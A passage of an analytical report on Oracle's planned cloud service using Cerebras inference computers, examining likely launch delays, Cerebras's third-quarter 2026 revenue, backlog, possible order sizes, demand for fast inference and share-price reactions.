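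The length of Amazon's delay gives a worse result for Oracle. If Oracle privately plans to open in mid-2027 and slips by as much as Amazon has, its service would open between February and May 2028. The total time is probably a better guide than the delay, because Amazon's original schedule was extremely short. Oracle announced its plan after Amazon's delay was public, and allowed itself up to fourteen months.

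Oracle could also meet its 2027 date by opening the service to only some customers. OpenAI opened Codex-Spark to one group of subscribers and Sol's Ultrafast mode to selected customers, and Amazon is offering its own fast chip in limited preview. Some developers may therefore have to wait months for access after Oracle's service launches.

### Which models customers can use

Companies that use Cerebras machines mostly run their own models or open-weight models. OpenAI runs its own. Core42 started with the open-weight gpt-oss-120B, and Amazon promised both open models and its own Nova models. Sacra reports that Meta uses Cerebras to serve its Llama models to developers, and that Cognition runs its own coding model, SWE-1.5, at up to 950 tokens per second.

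If Oracle follows this pattern, it will begin with open models and any models that AI labs run on clusters they reserve. OpenAI may prefer to sell the fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol itself while capacity is scarce, so OCI customers may not get it.

OpenAI can also run its fast models on other hardware, as it did with Astra. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) tested OpenAI's own inference chip on several leading open models and found that it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. They do not list Cerebras among the competitors, so the result does not show whether OpenAI's chip is faster than Cerebras's. The chip does give OpenAI a third place to run its next fast model.

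### What Oracle would add

If everyone keeps to schedule, AWS will open its Cerebras service by the end of March, before Oracle opens its own, and Microsoft may have one in 2027. Developers who only want speed can already go to Cerebras directly.

In March, Amazon described the combined system as "available exclusively through Amazon Bedrock", probably referring to the version with Trainium chips. General Compute also has early access to Cerebras's software for splitting requests, so Amazon evidently does not have sole rights to the technique.

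Besides its existing customers, Oracle could have another advantage if it includes Cerebras computers in its Dedicated AI Clusters, because a customer could then reserve the computers and run a private model on them. Amazon's March announcement was about models that AWS would offer through Bedrock, which is less useful to a lab with its own model.

Other companies' clouds give Cerebras data centers to house its machines, as well as customers. Feldman has also told analysts that long waits for GPUs create an opportunity to sell hardware.

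### Why these cases give no reliable rate of delay

Only three of the plans can be judged so far. Amazon's is late, OpenAI's first capacity is behind schedule, and AMD's arrived on time. Even if these were three independent samples of how such projects go, two delays out of three would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true delay rate anywhere from 9% to 99%.

The count also depends on the definition of a delay. Cerebras publicly promised OpenAI only that deployment would begin in 2026, and it did, so that plan could count as on time. AMD's plan could equally count as incomplete, and therefore delayed, because it covers one model and may not use the promised racks. Depending on these choices, the number of delays ranges from one to three. Including Core42, which offered gpt-oss-120B on Cerebras machines in the month OpenAI released it, would also lower the rate of delays.

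The projects are also not independent. They share one supplier, and the Amazon, AMD and Nvidia designs all need Cerebras's software for moving caches. A fault in that software could delay several projects at once, while a fix would help them all, including Oracle's if it splits its requests. The causes of past delays are therefore a better guide to Oracle's prospects than the number of delays. OpenAI's deployment was slowed by a lack of buildings, which should affect Oracle less, but Oracle, like Amazon, must fit wafers into a large existing cloud. If AWS opens its service by 31 March, Cerebras will have done this once, with nine months left for Oracle to do the same.

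## What company accounts and share prices show

Cerebras published its results for the third quarter of 2026 on 12 November, sixteen days after the Oracle announcement. The quarter ended on 30 September, so the results include no revenue from the OCI service, but they help in judging the plan because they show how fast Cerebras is growing, how much it depends on OpenAI and what limits its deliveries.

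### Two measures of revenue

Cerebras had revenue of $210.8 million in the quarter, 55% more than a year earlier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on the company's filing with the American securities regulator. That figure follows GAAP, the standard American accounting rules. Core revenue, the company's own preferred measure, rose 70% to $230.9 million.

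GAAP revenue and core revenue differ mainly in how they treat warrants, which give their holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Cerebras has given warrants to some large customers, and accountants treat them as a discount. If a customer pays $100 and receives warrants worth $10, GAAP revenue is $90 and core revenue is $100. Cerebras also passes some data-centre costs on to customers at almost no profit. It counts those payments in GAAP revenue but not in core revenue, though this adjustment is smaller.

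The table combines these figures with those in Cerebras's August release. The third-quarter pass-through figure is the amount needed to make the others add up.

| Millions of dollars | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and other services | 126.0 | 141.9 |
| Hardware | 54.1 | 68.9 |
| **GAAP revenue** | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Plus cost of customer warrants | 44.3 | 36.4 |
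| Minus pass-through revenue | 14.5 | 16.3 |
| **Core revenue** | 209.9 | 230.9 |

Reports differed on whether Cerebras's quarterly revenue beat analysts' forecast of $214.7 million. 24/7 Wall St. compared the forecast with GAAP revenue and reported a narrow miss, while Wheatley compared it with core revenue and reported a comfortable beat. Wheatley's comparison is probably the right one, because Cerebras had told investors in August to expect core revenue of $214 million to $216 million, and analysts usually forecast the measure a company gives guidance on.

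Core revenue is a fair guide to what customers paid, but it leaves out the cost to existing shareholders, who own a smaller share of the company once customers use their warrants. At the end of June, Cerebras still had about $1.1 billion of warrants to deduct from future revenue.

These figures don't show whether Oracle received warrants, because they all predate the announcement. If it did, Oracle would get part of its payment back as shares, and the deal would be worth less to Cerebras than its price. The deductions would probably grow once Oracle started buying.

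### A loss and a "surprise profit"

Cerebras lost 67 cents per share under GAAP, yet Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) described a surprise profit. The profit comes from the company's adjusted accounts, in which core net income was $29.8 million, according to Securities Times' *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026). (Wheatley attributes the 67-cent loss to the adjusted accounts, which cannot be right if those accounts show a profit.)

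Even the adjusted profit did not come from selling computers and computing. Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026) gives a gross margin (the share of revenue left after direct costs) of 20% and operating expenses of $266.2 million. These figures imply an operating loss of about $224 million, which includes $155.1 million for paying staff in shares and $36.4 million for warrants. The remaining $32 million matches the core operating margin of -14% that Wheatley reports.

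Cerebras therefore made an operating loss by its own preferred measure, but other income, most likely interest on its cash, more than covered it. After raising $6.4 billion in its share offering, the company held $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. With that much money, it is very unlikely to fail before Oracle's service opens.

### OpenAI and the other customers

Cloud services brought in two-thirds of Cerebras's GAAP revenue, and cloud revenue grew 265% in a year. Cerebras hopes to sell machines to Oracle, but its hardware revenue fell 29%, from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. More than half of that fall comes from the warrant deductions. Yicai puts core hardware revenue at $86 million, 11% below the previous year.

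OpenAI accounted for 34% of the quarter's revenue. If all of that was for cloud services, OpenAI paid $72 million to $79 million, depending on which measure of revenue the percentage refers to, and all other cloud customers together paid $66 million to $70 million. Cerebras's entire cloud revenue a year earlier was $39 million, so spending by the other customers has grown by at least 70%, but it is still small.

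In its August release, Cerebras warned investors about its dependence on a few customers. It named OpenAI, Amazon's AWS and two Abu Dhabi organisations (the technology group G42 and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence). OpenAI's share of revenue should rise as more of its machines start running. OpenAI's agreement, worth more than $20 billion, makes up roughly three-quarters of Cerebras's $26.1 billion backlog.

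Oracle would give Cerebras another large customer, but one that depends partly on OpenAI, which buys a great deal of computing from both companies. If OpenAI cut its spending, Cerebras would have more machines to offer Oracle, but Oracle would have less income to buy them.

### Cerebras's shortage of buildings

Cerebras says it is short of data-centre space, not chips, and that this has delayed OpenAI's first capacity. It also says its processors do not need three things in short supply across the industry: HBM, 3-nanometre manufacturing, and CoWoS, the TSMC packaging method that joins processors to HBM.

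The balance sheet gives this explanation only limited support. If finished machines were waiting for buildings, one might expect inventories to grow, but they fell from $63.6 million to $32.7 million in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, property and equipment more than doubled to $987 million. Cerebras may count machines for its own cloud as equipment even before it has somewhere to run them, so the fall in inventories does not disprove the shortage.

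By November, Cerebras had secured 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, and it will need much of that soon. It expects core revenue of $940 million to $960 million in 2026 and plans to triple its revenue in 2027, to about $2.85 billion. Starting from the $320 million it expects in the fourth quarter of 2026, revenue would have to grow by about 35% every quarter and pass $1 billion in the last quarter of 2027. If Cerebras earned all its 2027 revenue by renting out capacity at OpenAI's average price, assuming payment over three to four years, it would need an average of 320 to 430 megawatts in use during the year, and a site that opened in December would add little to that average.

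Filling the buildings will also be expensive. The planned 700 megawatts could power about 26,000 CS-3s at 27 kilowatts each. At $500,000 per machine, a price based on Xie and colleagues' estimate, they would sell for $13 billion. Cerebras's core gross margin on hardware was 39% in the second quarter, so building them might cost the company about $8 billion, nearly as much as the cash and investments it held in June. Wheatley reports that the company is evaluating financing options.

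Oracle could ease both problems. It already has buildings and power, and if it buys the machines, Cerebras gets paid around the time of delivery. When Cerebras runs machines in its own cloud, it pays for them upfront and earns the money back over several years.

### Oracle's limits

By March 2026, Oracle's customers had contracted to buy $553 billion of future services, more than three times as much as a year earlier and 21 times Cerebras's current backlog. Oracle has to find buildings, electricity and chips for those contracts, and it cannot use the space Cerebras machines occupy for GPUs. If a building opens late, Oracle will probably give priority to customers it already owes capacity.

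Published figures for Oracle's capital spending in financial year 2027, which ends in May, range from about $70 billion to $90–95 billion. The figures could describe the same plan if the lower one covers only Oracle's own spending and the higher one adds equipment that customers pay for. Customers would then be funding $20 billion to $25 billion, or roughly a quarter of the total. Alternatively, the lower figure could be an older forecast.

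A customer can either pay Oracle in advance, and Oracle then uses the money to buy the chips, or buy the chips itself and pay Oracle to house and run them.

Suppose an AI lab wants to use $1 billion of machines for four years. In an ordinary rental, Oracle buys the machines and might charge the lab $350 million a year plus running costs. If the lab goes bankrupt after two years, Oracle has recovered only $700 million of the $1 billion and must find another customer for the machines. If the lab buys the machines instead, Oracle earns less each year but has no machines to pay off.

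This arrangement would be especially attractive to Oracle for Cerebras computers, because many companies would rent a second-hand GPU but far fewer have software and engineers ready to use a wafer. But a lab is unlikely to let others use machines it has paid for. To serve the enterprises and developers whom the companies also named as customers, Oracle would have to pay for some machines itself or persuade Cerebras to keep owning them and share the revenue.

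### What the backlog includes

Cerebras's backlog rose from $25.4 billion at the end of June to $26.1 billion at the end of September. Wheatley wrote that this small increase did little to settle concerns that the deals with Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft "are on the small side".

TMTPost's *AI芯片公司Cerebras美股盘前大涨近20%* dates the figure to 30 September, about two weeks before Microsoft signed, so the figure could not include Microsoft's order.

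Oracle's case is less certain because the companies announced their deal on 27 October without saying when they had signed it. If they signed in September, the backlog would include any purchases Oracle had committed to. The backlog rose by $0.7 billion, but new contracts must have exceeded that because the backlog shrinks as Cerebras delivers orders. Adding back all of the quarter's revenue gives about $0.9 billion of new contracts from all customers. Oracle could have committed to at most that amount by the end of September, unless another customer cancelled an order.

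Wheatley's inference is stronger for Amazon, which announced its partnership in March. Cerebras's managers said in August that the backlog still contained nothing from AWS. Backlog counts only binding commitments, so an agreement to buy machines as demand appears adds nothing to it, even if the cloud company eventually buys thousands. Oracle's agreement could be of that kind. The backlog on 31 December will be the first that must include any commitments from both Oracle and Microsoft. A rise of several billion dollars would suggest that at least one of them has placed a big order.

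The revenue forecast for 2027 is more informative for now. In August, Cerebras expected revenue of $880 million to $890 million in 2026 and planned to "more than triple" it in 2027, which implied at least $2.66 billion. In November, with both deals signed, it spoke of tripling a higher 2026 figure, which gives about $2.85 billion. The forecast rose by $0.2 billion at most, enough for about 400 machines that would draw 11 megawatts.

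Cerebras may have allowed for the Oracle deal in its August plan, since large deals take months to negotiate. It may also expect Oracle to buy mostly after 2027, or be forecasting cautiously. A lack of buildings is a poor explanation for the forecast, because Oracle would supply its own. The simplest explanation is that Cerebras does not expect Oracle and Microsoft to add much to its revenue in 2027.

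### How large an order could be

At the average price in OpenAI's agreement with Cerebras, about $27 million per megawatt, a hypothetical 50-megawatt order would come to $1.3 billion. That price is based on Cerebras's figure of more than $20 billion for the deal. In January, Bloomberg's sources had put the deal at more than $10 billion, which would halve the estimate, but Cerebras's later figure is better evidence because it comes from a party to the contract.

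Oracle would probably pay less per megawatt than OpenAI. Cerebras hosts OpenAI's machines, so OpenAI's price has to cover buildings, electricity, cooling and staff for several years. Oracle would provide most of these itself and might pay only for the machines, software and support. At $500,000 per CS-3, the machines alone cost about $18.5 million per megawatt. If Oracle buys less than OpenAI, it might get a smaller discount, which would narrow the difference in price.

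The table shows three possible orders at both prices. The last column assumes Cerebras delivers all the machines in 2027 and counts their full price as revenue that year.

| Size of order | CS-3s | Value at OpenAI's price | Value of machines alone | Machines as share of 2027 revenue target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megawatts | 370 | $0.27 billion | $0.19 billion | 6% |
| 50 megawatts | 1,850 | $1.3 billion | $0.93 billion | 32% |
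| 200 megawatts | 7,400 | $5.3 billion | $3.7 billion | 130% |

Cerebras cannot be expecting to deliver 200 megawatts of machines to Oracle in 2027, because that would bring in more than its whole revenue target. Even 50 megawatts looks high, since it would leave only $1.9 billion of that target to come from OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and everyone else. Ten megawatts would fit easily within the target and would be a plausible size for a new service.

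The type of contract could affect Cerebras's accounts as much as the size of the order. If Oracle rented 50 megawatts for four years at OpenAI's price, Cerebras would earn about $330 million in a full year, and less in 2027 because the service opens partway through that year. If Oracle bought the machines, Cerebras could report $930 million within a few months and then nothing more until Oracle bought again.

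An order of $0.93 billion would be 1.0% to 1.3% of Oracle's reported capital spending for one year. Oracle could easily afford that, so the size of the order will depend more on how many of its customers want fast inference than on its cost.

### Whether fast inference is a niche

The market for faster AI services may be small because many uses don't need the speed. An adult reads about 250 words a minute, or five to six tokens per second, so a service that writes 50 tokens per second is already much faster than the reader. In many other uses, such as processing documents overnight, nobody is waiting for the output. Even a programmer who uses agents can start ten slow ones on separate tasks and check the results later, which may get as much done as one fast agent for less money.

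Cerebras's size fits this view. Its entire revenue target for 2027 would buy about 71 megawatts of Nvidia's newest systems at the highest price Huang has given, while Oracle alone is planning for several thousand megawatts.

Feldman says speed "opens entirely new markets" and that demand for it is already enormous. The main example is agents, which can usefully write faster than people read because nobody reads most of their output. Using ten agents also can't finish a task ten times sooner if each step depends on the one before. Cerebras also points to the security company CrowdStrike, which uses fast inference to check companies' network traffic as it passes, where a slow model would delay the traffic.

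Part of the disagreement is about whether to count tokens or spending, since fast inference could be a small share of all tokens and a much larger share of spending. Suppose 5% of tokens are fast and cost six times as much as ordinary ones, the price ratio OpenAI plans for GPT-6.2 Astra from March 2027. Fast tokens would then account for 24% of spending, or 14% at Astra's current ratio of three. But GPUs can serve some of that market, as they do for Astra's fast mode, so Cerebras and its partners would not get all of the money.

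Cerebras's cloud revenue has more than tripled in a year, but this does not prove general demand, because over half of it now seems to come from OpenAI. OpenAI may use the speed well, or it may have bought more than it needs. Other cloud customers spend $66 million to $70 million a quarter, which is better evidence of general demand, though a shortage of capacity may have limited their spending.

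At OpenAI's price, 50 megawatts would cost Oracle $85 million to $110 million per quarter. To cover that, Oracle would need OCI customers to spend more on Cerebras inference than all of Cerebras's cloud customers except OpenAI do today. Oracle could reach that level quickly if a large AI lab reserved most of the machines. With only enterprises and small developers as customers, it would probably take much longer.

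### What the share price reveals

Cerebras sold its shares to the public at $185 each in May. 24/7 Wall St. reports that they were trading below that price just before the November results, despite the Oracle announcement two weeks earlier.

Reuters reported that the shares rose about 17% on 13 November, the day after the results. Other reports gave rises of up to nearly 20%, but those were for trading outside normal hours. A 17% rise would have brought the shares back to $185 only if they had closed at $158 or higher the day before.

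Cerebras reported its adjusted profit and the Microsoft agreement at the same time as it raised its forecast for the year. It predicted fourth-quarter core revenue of $310 million to $330 million, above the $271.2 million analysts had expected. Cerebras also mentioned Oracle's plan in its results, but investors had known about that since October, so it probably contributed little to the rise.

Three months earlier, in August, the shares had fallen more than 18% in premarket trading the day after the second-quarter results, according to Reuters' *Cerebras slumps as mixed quarterly results test AI growth narrative* (2026). Core revenue had just doubled, and Cerebras was already promising to more than triple its revenue in 2027. The company's prospects probably changed less than its share price did in August and November. Investors were comparing each set of results with their expectations,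 which had fallen between the two reports.

Cerebras's share price on 27 October is even harder to interpret. Investors learned that day that Oracle would offer Cerebras computers, which was good news for Cerebras. They also learned that Oracle would offer Google's TPUs and OpenAI's Jalapeño and buy many more Nvidia GPUs, which meant more competition for the same customers. The price that day reflected all of this news, along with movements in the wider stock market.

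On 1 December, Nvidia, Cerebras's largest competitor, agreed to help sell Cerebras's machines. Prior wrote on 5 December that worries about OpenAI's spending had overshadowed the boost from that agreement, and that the relationship with OpenAI was moving Cerebras's shares more than any technology partnership. That makes sense because OpenAI accounts for about three-quarters of Cerebras's backlog. If investors came to expect OpenAI to take a tenth less than it had agreed to, Cerebras would lose $2 billion of expected revenue, more than twice the value of the machines in a 50-megawatt order from Oracle.

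An order of that size might not noticeably move Cerebras's share price. If the stock market valued Cerebras at $40 billion, selling $0.93 billion of machines at a 39% gross margin would bring in a gross profit of about $0.36 billion, or 0.9% of the company's value. Shares in a young technology company often move by more than that on a day without news. A much bigger jump would mean that investors were hoping for more orders from Oracle or from other cloud companies that might follow it.
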